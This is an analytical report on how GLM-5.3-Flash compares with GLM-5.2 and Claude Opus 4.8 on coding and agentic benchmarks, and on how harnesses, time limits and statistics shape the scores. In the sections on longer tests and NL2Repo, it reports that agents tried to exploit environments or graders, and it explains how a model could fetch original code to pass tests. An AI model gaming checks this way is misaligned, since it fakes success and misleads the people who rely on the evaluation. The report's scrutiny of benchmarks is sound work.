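# GLM-5.3-Flash on coding and agentic benchmarks, compared with GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8

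## The three models and how such tests are scored

GLM-5.3-Flash is a large language model from Zhipu, a Beijing company that trades abroad as Z.ai. Zhipu released it on 26 August 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run it on their own machines. Zhipu promotes it mainly for writing software and for agentic work, in which a model completes a task in many steps using tools such as a terminal or office software. Developers compare models on such work with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for grading them. At the release, Zhipu compared the model with GLM-5.2, its own larger model from June, and Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from the American company Anthropic that customers can use only through Anthropic's service or its partners.

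### What Zhipu claimed

*glm-5.3-flash*, a catalogue page from Cloudflare, an internet company that hosts the model, describes the model as better than GLM-5.2 both on benchmarks and in "real-world workloads", for a tenth of the cost, and as "approaching Claude Opus 4.8 on coding and agentic benchmarks". Zhipu's own documentation page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, makes a slightly narrower claim, that on six coding and agentic benchmarks the model "consistently outperforms" GLM-5.2 and approaches Opus 4.8 "overall".

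To beat GLM-5.2 consistently, GLM-5.3-Flash has to win every comparison, but it can approach Opus 4.8 overall even if it loses some tests badly, as long as it makes up for them elsewhere. Zhipu named no margin for Opus 4.8, so a gap of three points or ten could count as close. The mention of real-world workloads is even harder to check, because benchmark tasks only approximate them.

Zhipu made stronger claims in Chinese than in English. According to *智谱发布今日上线并开源多模态模型GLM-5.3-Flash* (杨, 2026), a report on the news site DoNews, Zhipu said in its launch statement that the model surpasses GLM-5.2 in every benchmark and in actual use, and that it is on a par with Opus 4.8 at programming in a test Zhipu built itself. The more cautious English wording is the one to judge the results against.

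### The models

| | GLM-5.3-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Zhipu | Zhipu | Anthropic |
| Release date | 26 August 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 28 May 2026 |
| Total parameters | 320 billion | about 744 billion | undisclosed |
| Active parameters | 18 billion | about 40 billion | undisclosed |
| Input | text, images, video | text | text, images |
| Licence | MIT, open weights | MIT, open weights | proprietary |
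| Price per million input tokens | $0.15 (Cloudflare's rate) | $1.40 | $5 |
| Price per million output tokens | $0.50 (Cloudflare's rate) | $4.40 | $25 |

Zhipu's release log, *New Released*, gives the dates of the two GLM models, and the company's code page, *GLM-5* (2026), gives the size of GLM-5.2. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* (2026) lists the new model's three kinds of input and its MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports the same licence for GLM-5.2.

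Both GLM models are mixtures of experts. Many of their layers contain a large number of alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token (a word fragment that the model reads or writes). In GLM-5.3-Flash, each token passes through 8 of 288 experts, plus one that all tokens share, according to the hosting company Featherless. All 320 billion parameters must therefore be held in memory, but only 18 billion, the active parameters, are used for any one token. The number of active parameters strongly affects the cost of running a model. By that measure, GLM-5.3-Flash needs less than half as much computation per token as GLM-5.2.

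Zhipu also changed how the model uses earlier text. Most layers keep a running summary of what came before, and the rest look up selected passages in full. This saves computation, which matters in agentic work because the record of a long session can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Despite its name, GLM-5.3-Flash is a separate model from GLM-5.3, the larger model that Zhipu had announced on 14 August. Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) explains that GLM-5.3 has the same base model, the product of the first and broadest stage of training, as GLM-5.2. Zhipu improved it through post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to carry out tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash has a new base, trained on 30 trillion tokens of text and other media, according to its model card, the technical sheet that comes with the download. AMAImedia's *GLM-5.3-Flash*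 is an edited copy of that card. A score for GLM-5.3 is therefore not evidence about GLM-5.3-Flash. The licences also differ, as the consultancy IntuitionLabs notes that GLM-5.3's has a revenue threshold, which the MIT licence does not. Featherless describes "Flash" as a price tier, so the name does not indicate speed. Before its release, GLM-5.3-Flash had a trial on Chinese-made chips under the name Ox Alpha, and TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) confirms that they are the same model.

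The Opus 4.8 prices are Anthropic's published rates. Apidog, a software company, took the GLM-5.2 prices from the public listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the table uses Cloudflare's prices because Zhipu's launch article had no plain table of standard rates (van Weelie, 2026, *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3-Flash*). At these prices, GLM-5.3-Flash costs about a ninth as much as GLM-5.2, close to the advertised tenth. Opus 4.8 costs 33 times as much as GLM-5.3-Flash per input token and 50 times as much per output token, and Zhipu's launch figure of one fortieth falls between the two.

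A third rate matters in long tasks. At every step, the model receives the whole session so far again, and services bill the repeated part at a discount. This discounted rate is $0.03 per million tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash at Cloudflare and about $0.26 for GLM-5.2. The cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, so it has to be measured separately.

### One task from start to grade

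Suppose the task is to repair a program that prints the wrong due date on invoices issued on 29 February. The benchmark provides a container, which is a sealed virtual computer holding the program's files, and an instruction describing the fault. It also includes a set of automatic checks that are hidden from the model.

The model only produces text, so a program called the harness acts on the files for it. The harness starts the container and sends the model the instruction and a list of tools for reading files, editing files and running commands. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured request, perhaps to run the program with a February date. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the record and sends the record back. If the output shows the wrong date, the model can request the file that calculates it, change a line and run the program again. This can take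 dozens of rounds, and it ends when the model signals that the work is finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or tokens.

To grade an attempt, the harness copies the hidden checks into the container and runs them. If they all pass, the task counts as solved. A repair that fixes the result for February but breaks it for March usually scores zero, the same as no repair. The benchmark score is the share of tasks solved.

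Several choices in this procedure affect the score even when the model stays the same. The first is the harness. A harness that cuts off long outputs may hide the line containing the error, and one with a good search tool saves the model many steps. Harnesses can also introduce faults. Zhipu tested its February model, GLM-5, with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and stated in the model card, *GLM-5*, that it had to fix problems Claude Code had introduced into the test environment. Zhipu used Claude Code again in August for its in-house coding test, and this choice may have suited Anthropic's model slightly better than Zhipu's.

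Time limits are also part of the harness, and they vary widely. In August, Zhipu allowed six hours on two coding benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE, according to the model card that AMAImedia copied. For GLM-5, it had allowed ten minutes per task on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use. Under a short limit, a slow model fails tasks it would have solved with more time, so server speed can affect scores that seem to measure only skill.

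A benchmark score is hard to interpret without the model's effort level, a setting for how much it reasons before it answers or acts. GLM-5.3-Flash has three levels, low, high and max, and Featherless lists max as the default. Opus 4.8 defaults to high, with "extra" and max above it, and Anthropic recommends "extra" for difficult tasks and long unattended work. A tester who leaves both models on their defaults therefore runs GLM-5.3-Flash at its top setting and Opus 4.8 two steps below its own. Setting both to max is fairer, though max does not mean the same amount of reasoning in both models.

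The number of attempts matters because a model's output is partly random, so the same model may solve the invoice task on one run and fail it on the next. Some testers run each task once. Others average several runs, which gives a steadier score. Zhipu averaged three on Toolathlon Verified, another test of tool use. Counting the best of several runs instead of averaging them produces higher scores.

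The grading method can also affect a score. Automatic checks are consistent, but they can be so narrow that they reject a correct fix, or so loose that they accept a workaround that doesn't solve the problem. When the output is a report or a conversation, testers often use another language model as the judge, as Zhipu did with Google's Gemini 3 Pro when it tested GLM-5 on MCP-Atlas. Judge models have their own biases, so a different judge may give a different score. Correcting the tasks can also change scores, so only results from the same version of a test are comparable. Zhipu, for example, reported GLM-5's results on both the standard Terminal-Bench 2.0 and a version in which it had clarified ambiguous instructions.

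### What the numbers mean

Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves at the first attempt. Allowing more attempts raises the score. A model with a one-half chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a seven-eighths chance of solving it at least once in three. Scores are more precise on tests with more tasks. With 100 tasks and a true success rate of 80 per cent, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or four percentage points, so a lead of two or three points may be luck. At the same success rate, the standard error would be about one point on CyberGym, a security test with 1,507 tasks that Zhipu ran for GLM-5.

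Elo ratings come from chess and suit work that has no single right answer. A judge sees two models' answers to the same task and picks the better one, and a formula turns many such choices into a rating for each model. The difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins, E, for model A against model B:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. A model is expected to win half the time against an opponent with the same rating, 64 per cent of the time with a 100-point lead, and 91 per cent with a 400-point lead. The scale has no fixed zero, so ratings from different pools of models cannot be compared. GDPval-AA v2, a test of office work in Zhipu's August table, uses this kind of scale.

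A composite index combines several tests into one figure. The best known here is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models. The education company DeepLearning.AI described the index as a weighted average of ten evaluations in its article *GLM-5 Scales Up*, but counted nine in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written after the August release of GLM-5.3. Artificial Analysis gives the index a new version number when its contents or weights change. These changes can raise or lower the score of an unchanged model, so scores from different versions cannot be compared.

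Many benchmarks have public tasks, which can end up in the text that companies use to train their models. A model may then score well from memory. A held-out test set avoids this by keeping its tasks private, but outsiders cannot inspect them for errors. The protection is weaker for closed models, since an evaluator has to send the tasks to the maker's or a partner's servers, while it can run an open-weight model on its own servers.

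A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. If a model scores 95 per cent on a test of 100 tasks, a better model can improve on that only in the remaining five, and some of those may be faulty. Two models can then look equal even though one would do far better on harder work.

### Who runs the test

A model's maker usually publishes scores first and knows how to get the best out of its own model. It also chooses which benchmarks to report and which harness to use, and it has little reason to take the same care with a competitor's model. Its numbers can therefore be accurate and still favour its own model. Benchmark developers know their tasks and graders best and can put every model through the same procedure, but they may not test a given model at all. An outside evaluator such as Artificial Analysis applies the same procedure to each model across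 many benchmarks and has no model of its own to promote, though others may disagree with its choice of tests and settings.

A single table can mix scores from the developer and outside testers. According to Featherless, Artificial Analysis produced the GDPval-AA v2 figure in Zhipu's August table, and Zhipu produced the rest. The company Andon Labs had earlier tested GLM-5 independently on Vending Bench 2, in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business for a year.

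Repeating a result can also make it look better supported than it is. On Hugging Face, where people download the model, a contributor proposed adding three of its scores to the site's structured records. In the proposal, on the page *GLM-5.3-Flash*, the contributor wrote that they had read the numbers off the chart in Zhipu's model card and had no verification token to attach because nobody had rerun the tests.

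## What was known before the release, June to August 2026

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, less than three weeks after Opus 4.8 came out, and compared the two models in its launch table. That table, in the model card *GLM-5.2-FP8*, is the baseline for the August claim. The further GLM-5.2 was behind Opus 4.8 on a benchmark, the more GLM-5.3-Flash would have to improve on GLM-5.2's score to approach Opus 4.8.

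### GLM-5.2 against Opus 4.8 in June

| Test | Who ran GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Zhipu | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Zhipu | 62.1 | 69.2 |
| DeepSWE | Zhipu | 46.2 | 58.0 |
| NL2Repo | Zhipu | 48.9 | 69.7 |
| MCP-Atlas | Zhipu | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| FrontierSWE (dominance) | Proximal | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| PostTrainBench | the benchmark's developers | 34.3 | 37.2 |
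| SWE-Marathon | Abundant AI | 13.0 | 26.0 |

GLM-5.2 almost matched Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE and MCP-Atlas, but scored half as much on SWE-Marathon. Zhipu highlighted Terminal-Bench, where its code page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, describes GLM-5.2 as "within a few points" of Opus 4.8.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, including system administration, data processing and security work. Terminal-Bench (2026) released this version in May after repairing 28 faulty tasks, and credited Zhipu's earlier corrections with helping to fix 11 of them. Zhipu obtained the 81.0 and 85.0 with Terminus 2, a harness that works with any maker's model, and allowed four hours per task. The 85.0 for Opus 4.8 is surprisingly high, since the model scores only 74.6 in the same harness and 78.9 in Claude Code on the official leaderboard.

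The time limit is a likely reason for the difference. *Benchmarks as Software*, the audit behind version 2.1, found that switching an OpenAI model from OpenAI's own harness to Terminus 2 lowered its score by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger budget per task closed the gap. Zhipu's generous limit may therefore have raised both scores. Zhipu's table also compares the models on their best reported harnesses, where GLM-5.2 leads Opus 4.8 by 82.7 to 78.9. However, Zhipu removed the time limit for GLM-5.2 in that run, while the Opus 4.8 figure matches the official leaderboard. The gap is also only three or four of the 89 tasks, so it remains uncertain which model does better on this test.

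The seven-point gap on SWE-bench Pro, which tests changes across several files in real software projects, is firmer. The public set has 731 tasks, according to Morph, a company that sells coding tools, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points. The two models may have been run in different harnesses, though. Zhipu ran GLM-5.2 in OpenHands, while the 69.2 for Opus 4.8 comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, according to the news site TerminalFeed.

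### Three longer tests

Zhipu also cited three benchmarks in which a model works for hours without help. Outside groups ran GLM-5.2 on all three, and the gap between it and Opus 4.8 varied widely across them.

FrontierSWE covers large programming, performance and research tasks, 17 of them in its first version. One task was to speed up a language model inside the software that serves it. Prime Intellect, which helped build that task, reported that agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task and solved almost none of them. The benchmark's developer, Proximal, therefore reported a "dominance" score, which appears to depend on the other models in the comparison. CodeSOTA, a site that collects results, listed Opus 4.8 at 83 in a group without GLM-5.2, while Zhipu's table listed it at 75.1. The near-tie in June means that the two models ranked close together, but both may have left most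 of the work unfinished.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an AI agent can train other AI models. The agent gets a small base model, a target test, one high-end graphics processor and ten hours to find training data, write the training program and submit an improved model. It does this for every pairing of four base models and seven tests, and its final score is a weighted average of the 28 trained models' scores. For comparison, the four models' developers' own trained versions averaged 51.1. In March, the best agent scored 23.2 and Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 13.9, so GLM-5.2's 34.3 was a large advance.

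GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 were roughly level, and sources disagree on which was ahead. The Decoder, a news site, reported that GLM-5.2 came second to Opus 4.8, while DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* put GLM-5.2 narrowly first, with Opus 4.8 at 34.1 instead of 37.2. A later research paper, *TrainExplorer* (2026), scored Opus 4.8 at 32.9. When Rank and colleagues repeated their runs, the standard deviation for most agents was between one and four points, which is as large as the differences between these reports.

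*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 projects that would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, such as writing a C compiler in Rust or building a working copy of Slack. An agent has between two and ten hours, and hidden tests check the finished software. Every system in the original study solved less than 30 per cent.

Abundant AI, which led the study, scored Opus 4.8 at 26.0 and GLM-5.2 at 13.0. If both models had the study's usual five attempts per project, the standard errors are about four points for Opus 4.8 and three for GLM-5.2. The gap is then unlikely to be due to chance, although five attempts at one project are less informative than attempts at five different ones. GLM-5.2's predecessor had scored 1.0, so Zhipu was improving quickly from a low base.

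GLM-5.2 also had mixed results against Opus in other June rankings. It was ahead of every version of Opus 4 on Code Arena's web development leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two results, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. On AA-Briefcase, a test of producing business documents, GLM-5.2 was 90 Elo points behind Opus 4.8, which corresponds to winning about 37 per cent of comparisons between the two.

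In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put GLM-5.2 at around the level of Opus 4.7 on traditional benchmarks, but found it weaker on tests that are harder for developers to train for. He suspected that Zhipu had trained it heavily on Claude's output, partly because it often identified itself as Claude, though that evidence is circumstantial. Some users he quoted preferred GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.8. One reported that it had repaired a server configuration in two hours after Opus 4.8 had failed. Another user, who had compared the models on everyday programming, found GLM-5.2 good at puzzle-like problems but poor at following basic instructions.

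### GLM-5.3 and the effect of further training

GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released on 14 August, differs from GLM-5.2 only in its post-training, so comparing the two shows how much Zhipu gained in two months without a new base model. The table below gives the main results from the *GLM-5.3* model card.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 85.0 |
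| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 | 21.1 |
| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 66.9 | 58.0 |
| NL2Repo | 48.9 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Toolathlon Verified | 59.9 | 73.0 | 76.2 |
| AutomationBench | 26.2 | 48.2 | 41.0 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 23.8 | 28.5 | 25.7 |
| CyberGym | 77.2 | 84.5 | 78.1 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 1508 | 1769 | 1588 |

GLM-5.3 made one of its largest coding gains on DeepSWE, where it scored 20.7 points higher than GLM-5.2 and 8.9 points higher than Opus 4.8. The benchmark has 113 programming tasks in 91 open-source projects, according to the research group Epoch AI. Its developer, Datacurve, wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the projects, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

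However, the comparison is slightly uneven. Zhipu allowed GLM-5.3 six hours per task, while the scores for the other two models are the same as in June, when the limit was two hours. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Zhipu ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code but reused GLM-5.2's score from Terminus 2. GLM-5.2 scored 82.7 in Claude Code, which reduces GLM-5.3's gain from 7.2 points to 5.5.

GLM-5.3 also improved on the long tests, but Zhipu ran two of them itself, whereas the June scores came from outside measurements. It reported 39.8 on PostTrainBench and 42.5 on a revised SWE-Marathon, where GLM-5.2 scored 19.4. For both tests, Zhipu replaced some automatic checks against cheating with inspection by a language model. It said the original checks had rejected valid work, which is plausible, but cheating is common in such tests. Desai and colleagues found attempts to exploit the environment or the grader in 13.8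 per cent of runs, and DeepLearning.AI reported that GLM-5.2 had tried such shortcuts during training more often than its predecessor.

GLM-5.3 also made large gains in computer security. It scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu delayed the release of the weights because of this ability. Factual knowledge changed much less, and the same article gives GLM-5.3 about 91.7 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with the 91.2 Zhipu had reported for GLM-5.2. Post-training had mainly improved what the model could do with tools.

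GLM-5.3 was still well behind Opus 4.8 on NL2Repo, in which a model builds a whole software project from a written description, but it was ahead on most other tests in the table. By 26 August, GLM-5.2 was therefore no longer Zhipu's strongest model, and it was easier to beat than GLM-5.3.

### Terminal-Bench 3.0 and saturation

GLM-5.2 scored 81 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and less than 5 per cent on Terminal-Bench 3.0. The newer test has 74 harder tasks across seven fields, and models must produce work ranging from program code to engineering drawings, mathematical proofs and musical scores. The announcement explained that many older tasks had become saturated and that leaderboard scores had bunched together.

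The benchmark's developers ran GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 themselves, both in Claude Code. GLM-5.2 scored 5.1 per cent (about 4 of 74 tasks), close to the 4.6 per cent Zhipu reported, and Opus 4.8 scored 21.1 per cent (about 16 tasks). GLM-5.2's score was therefore about a quarter of Opus 4.8's on version 3.0, compared with 95 per cent on version 2.1, according to Zhipu's figures. Version 2.1 had too few hard tasks to show how far apart the models were on difficult work.

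The gap between Anthropic's own models also widened, so the effect is probably not peculiar to GLM-5.2. Claude Fable 5, a stronger model than Opus 4.8, led it by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and 12.7 on version 3.0. A low ceiling may not be the whole explanation, since version 3.0 also covers more kinds of work and GLM-5.2 may have been weaker in the added fields.

Saturation also hides progress. GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 looks modest on version 2.1, but on version 3.0 it scored six times as high as GLM-5.2. It also beat Opus 4.8 on version 3.0, 28.3 to 21.1, a lead of about five of the 74 tasks. Zhipu ran that test itself, averaging three attempts per task with a ten-hour limit. A lead of this size on so few tasks is encouraging for Zhipu but not conclusive.

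Scores on version 2.1 have since moved closer to the maximum. The top three results in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* lie between 89.9 and 91.4 per cent, a difference of little more than one task. Zhipu still included this version among its tests for GLM-5.3-Flash, but a score close to that of Opus 4.8 on it is weak evidence of equal ability.

### The Ox Alpha preview

On 20 August, six days before its release, GLM-5.3-Flash appeared on OpenRouter and in the coding tool OpenCode under the name Ox Alpha, with no named maker. According to *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, the service was free for a week, with an allowance of 100 trillion tokens per day. A full day's allowance would have cost $15 million at Cloudflare's later price for input. The allowance does not show how many tokens developers actually used.

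Many suspected from the start that Ox Alpha came from Zhipu. It split text into tokens the same way as Zhipu's other models, and some of its answers were nearly identical to theirs. The other main candidate was DeepSeek, another Chinese company. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, written after the release, called Ox Alpha "popular". One developer wrote on Hugging Face that they had used it for extensive coding and had taken it for "GLM 5.5", a supposed later and stronger model. Another said they were going back to Kimi K3, a competing Chinese model.

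These impressions have some value because the developers formed them before an official name or launch table could influence them. Heavy use would also show that the service could carry a large load. But a free model with almost no limits attracts people who would never pay for Opus 4.8, as well as jobs where a failed attempt does no harm. Token counts also don't measure how many tasks succeeded, and they rise when a model needs more attempts.

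The few early scores were also uncertain. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, described independent results as inconsistent. Ox Alpha scored 87.5 per cent on Kingbench, a small test with tasks such as simulating a set of lifts and drawing a panda eating a hamburger. Tabbit, a site that reported earlier Kingbench results, gives 80 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 75 per cent for GLM-5.2. The test is worth 80 points, so Ox Alpha led Opus 4.8 by six points, less than the value of one ten-point task. Kingbench also ranks Opus 4.8 above its successor, Opus 5, which is a reason to be cautious about how it ranks strong models.

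## 26 August 2026: Zhipu's coding results

On release day, Zhipu published a table comparing GLM-5.3-Flash with GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and three newer competitors. Eden AI, which sells access to many models, reprints it in full in *GLM-5.3-Flash Benchmark vs Gemini, DeepSeek & GPT-5.6*. Four of the table's rows are coding tests.

| Test | GLM-5.3-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.7 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Vision-Exp |
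|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3 | 81.0 | 85.0 | 87.4 | 85.8 | 83.9 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 63.4 | 46.2 | 58.0 | 69.6 | 65.3 | 59.3 |
| NL2Repo | 56.3 | 48.9 | 69.7 | – | – | 57.7 |
| Zhipu's Z.ai Code Bench v1.0 | 29.0 | – | 29.5 | – | – | – |

GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's mid-priced model, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper one from Google, are both closed. DeepSeek-V4-Vision-Exp is a version of DeepSeek's V4 that can also read images.

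Most of the figures for GLM-5.3-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 match Zhipu's other publications. Zhipu's documentation page gives GLM-5.3-Flash's scores on DeepSWE and Z.ai Code Bench, and a Hugging Face contributor who transcribed the chart in the model card read its Terminal-Bench score as 84.3. The scores of GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on the three public tests match those in the *GLM-5.3* model card. The exception is GLM-5.3-Flash's NL2Repo score of 56.3, which comes from Eden AI's copy.

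NL2Repo is also missing from the chart. The contributor found six tests on it: Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSWE, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard expert questions), Agents' Last Exam, AutomationBench and GDPval-AA v2. These are probably the "six coding and agentic benchmarks" in Zhipu's claim. If so, the claim doesn't cover the coding test on which GLM-5.3-Flash was furthest behind Opus 4.8. Zhipu may just have lacked space, since the chart also omits Toolathlon Verified, on which GLM-5.3-Flash beat Opus 4.8.

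### Where the competitors' scores came from

vcruz305, in *GLM 5.3 Flash GGUF*, reproduced the text of Zhipu's model card when posting a compressed copy of the model. The footnotes give the settings of Zhipu's own runs in some detail, but no source for the competitors' coding scores.

The scores for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 date from June, so they are older than the settings. Other scores probably come from the models' makers. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a page that collects scores and their origins, traces a 72.7 on DeepSWE to OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.6. Zhipu had used the same figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in the GLM-5.3 card. The page also lists a 65.3 dated 13 August, the day Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash. Zhipu gives the same score for Gemini, so it probably came from Google.

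Only the comparison between GLM-5.3-Flash and the larger GLM-5.3 has clearly matching settings. Zhipu tested both in August, and its footnotes for the three public coding tests are identical in the two model cards. GLM-5.3 has more than twice as many active parameters but led by only 3.9 points on Terminal-Bench, 3.5 on DeepSWE and 1.7 on NL2Repo.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1

Merrill, Shaw and colleagues (2026) modelled the 89 tasks in *Terminal-Bench* on problems from real work. One task, quoted by the evaluation company Vals AI, is to train fastText, a small program for classifying text, on Yelp reviews. Each task has its own environment, a human-written solution and tests that check whether the model has succeeded. The tasks and the harness are public, so a model may have seen some of this material in training.

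According to Snorkel AI's page on the benchmark, version 2.1 corrected three kinds of fault. Some tasks depended on outside software that had changed since the benchmark was built, some had resource limits too tight for a valid solution to finish, and others had instructions that did not match the tests. The corrections changed some scores a lot, and the biggest gain Terminal-Bench reported was 12.1 per cent, for Claude Code with Opus 4.6.

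Zhipu ran GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code 2.1.207, with a six-hour limit and up to 65,536 tokens per response. The June scores for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 came from Terminus 2, so the row compares scores from two different harnesses. In Claude Code, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 84.3, GLM-5.2 scored 82.7, and Opus 4.8 scored 78.9 on the official leaderboard, though the time limits still differ. These scores reduce GLM-5.3-Flash's lead over GLM-5.2 to 1.6 points and put it 5.4 points ahead of Opus 4.8, which had been slightly ahead in the mixed comparison.

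A gap of 0.7 points on this test would mean very little even with identical settings. The test has 89 tasks, each worth about 1.1 points, so the gap is smaller than one task. GLM-5.3-Flash's score of 84.3 per cent corresponds to solving 75 of the 89.

For a model with a true success rate of 85 per cent, a single run has a standard error of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 89) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs has a larger error, because both scores can move. It is √2 × 3.8, or about 5.4 points. By the usual rule of thumb, a difference should be about twice its standard error before anyone treats it as real, which here means nearly 11 points. The best and worst of the six models in Zhipu's table are only 6.4 points apart.

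This calculation somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because both models attempt the same tasks. Both will solve most of the easy ones, and only the tasks that one solves and the other fails affect the difference. If there were six such tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √6/89, or 2.8 points, which is still four times the gap between GLM-5.3-Flash and Opus 4.8.

The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard uses five runs per task, but Zhipu's footnote doesn't give its number of runs. Zhipu's result is consistent with the claim that GLM-5.3-Flash approaches Opus 4.8, but equally consistent with a modest lead for either model. The 3.3-point improvement over GLM-5.2 amounts to three tasks and calls for the same caution.

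### DeepSWE

The models' scores differ more on DeepSWE. Each of its 113 tasks requires a substantial change to a real open-source project. theanonymousone (2026), in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*, shared a copy of the benchmark's site from 20 June that includes several examples. One task is to make Cliffy, a toolkit for building command-line programs, read its options from configuration files. Another is to make wasmi, a program that runs WebAssembly code, save a record of its state after a crash. Datacurve calculated that DeepSWE's instructions are about half as long as SWE-bench Pro's, while the solutions need 5.5 times as much code.

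Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the benchmark's technical page, describes the grading. The model works in a sealed container and commits its changes to the project's version history. A script then extracts these changes and applies them to a clean copy of the project in a second container, where the tests run. The second container, which Datacurve introduced in version 1.1, prevents anything else the model has altered, such as the software that runs the tests, from affecting the grade. The tests check how the program behaves, so a solution can pass even if it is organised differently from Datacurve's own.

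Zhipu used mini-swe-agent, the same simple harness as Datacurve's leaderboard. Zhipu allowed six hours per task and a context of 400,000 tokens, which is the most text the model could consider at once. GLM-5.3-Flash can handle about a million tokens, so this was not its most favourable setting. Epoch AI says the leaderboard counts an attempt as a failure if it runs out of time or context.

GLM-5.3-Flash scored 17.2 points higher than GLM-5.2, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If both scores came from single runs, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.5 points, so the gain would be more than 2.5 standard errors.

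The longer time limit probably explains little of the gain either, although GLM-5.2 had only two hours. In Datacurve's own test, GLM-5.2 produced an average of 78,000 tokens per task. That would take about 26 minutes at 50 tokens per second, roughly the speed that Artificial Analysis measured for GLM-5.3-Flash. GLM-5.2 may have been slower, and running programs would add time, but most attempts should have finished well within two hours. DeepSWE is therefore Zhipu's best evidence that GLM-5.3-Flash is better at coding than GLM-5.2.

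The 5.4-point lead over Opus 4.8 is less certain. On the single-run calculation, it is smaller than one standard error. But 63.4 per cent of 113 tasks is 71.6, which is not a whole number, so Zhipu probably averaged several runs. Datacurve ran each model four times and gave a margin of ±2 points for Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.3-Flash had a similar margin, the combined margin would be about three points, which is less than the lead. GLM-5.3-Flash may well have done better on these tasks, but another 113 tasks of the same kind could produce a different order.

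Scores also depend on who runs the test. Datacurve measured GLM-5.2 at 44 per cent, about two points below Zhipu's figure, and Opus 4.8 at 59 per cent, one point above Zhipu's figure. If GLM-5.3-Flash also scored two points lower in Datacurve's testing, its lead over Opus 4.8 would fall to about two points.

Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* notes that the instructions, tests and reference solutions are now in a public repository under an open licence. The tasks were online by 20 June, about three weeks after Opus 4.8 was released and more than two months before GLM-5.3-Flash was, so GLM-5.3-Flash had more opportunity to pick them up in training. There is no sign that it did, and the larger GLM-5.3 made a similar gain.

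On the leaderboard, an average task cost $13.22 with Opus 4.8 at max effort and $3.92 with GLM-5.2. Dividing by the share of tasks solved gives about $22 and $9 per solved task. The tokens GLM-5.2 used would have cost around 44 cents per task at GLM-5.3-Flash's prices, though GLM-5.3-Flash may need more or fewer tokens.

### NL2Repo

GLM-5.3-Flash had its largest deficit against Opus 4.8 on NL2Repo, where it was 13.4 points behind. The model starts with an empty folder and a long written specification of a Python library, and has to plan the library, write all its files and make it installable. The roughly one hundred specifications describe existing open-source libraries, and the grader runs each original library's tests on the new version. The score is the average share of tests passed, so an unfinished library can earn partial credit.

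This design makes cheating easy because the original library is usually available online. A model with internet access could install it with pip, Python's standard installer, or download its code with a tool such as curl. Zhipu used fixed rules and a language model judge to prevent unauthorised use of these tools. The company allowed a context of a million tokens and up to 64,000 tokens per response.

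Zhipu does not say in its footnote whether Opus 4.8 was subject to the same restrictions. If it was not, its score of 69.7 could be too high. A model could also score higher without cheating if it memorized a popular library's code during training, since that would make the library easier to rebuild.

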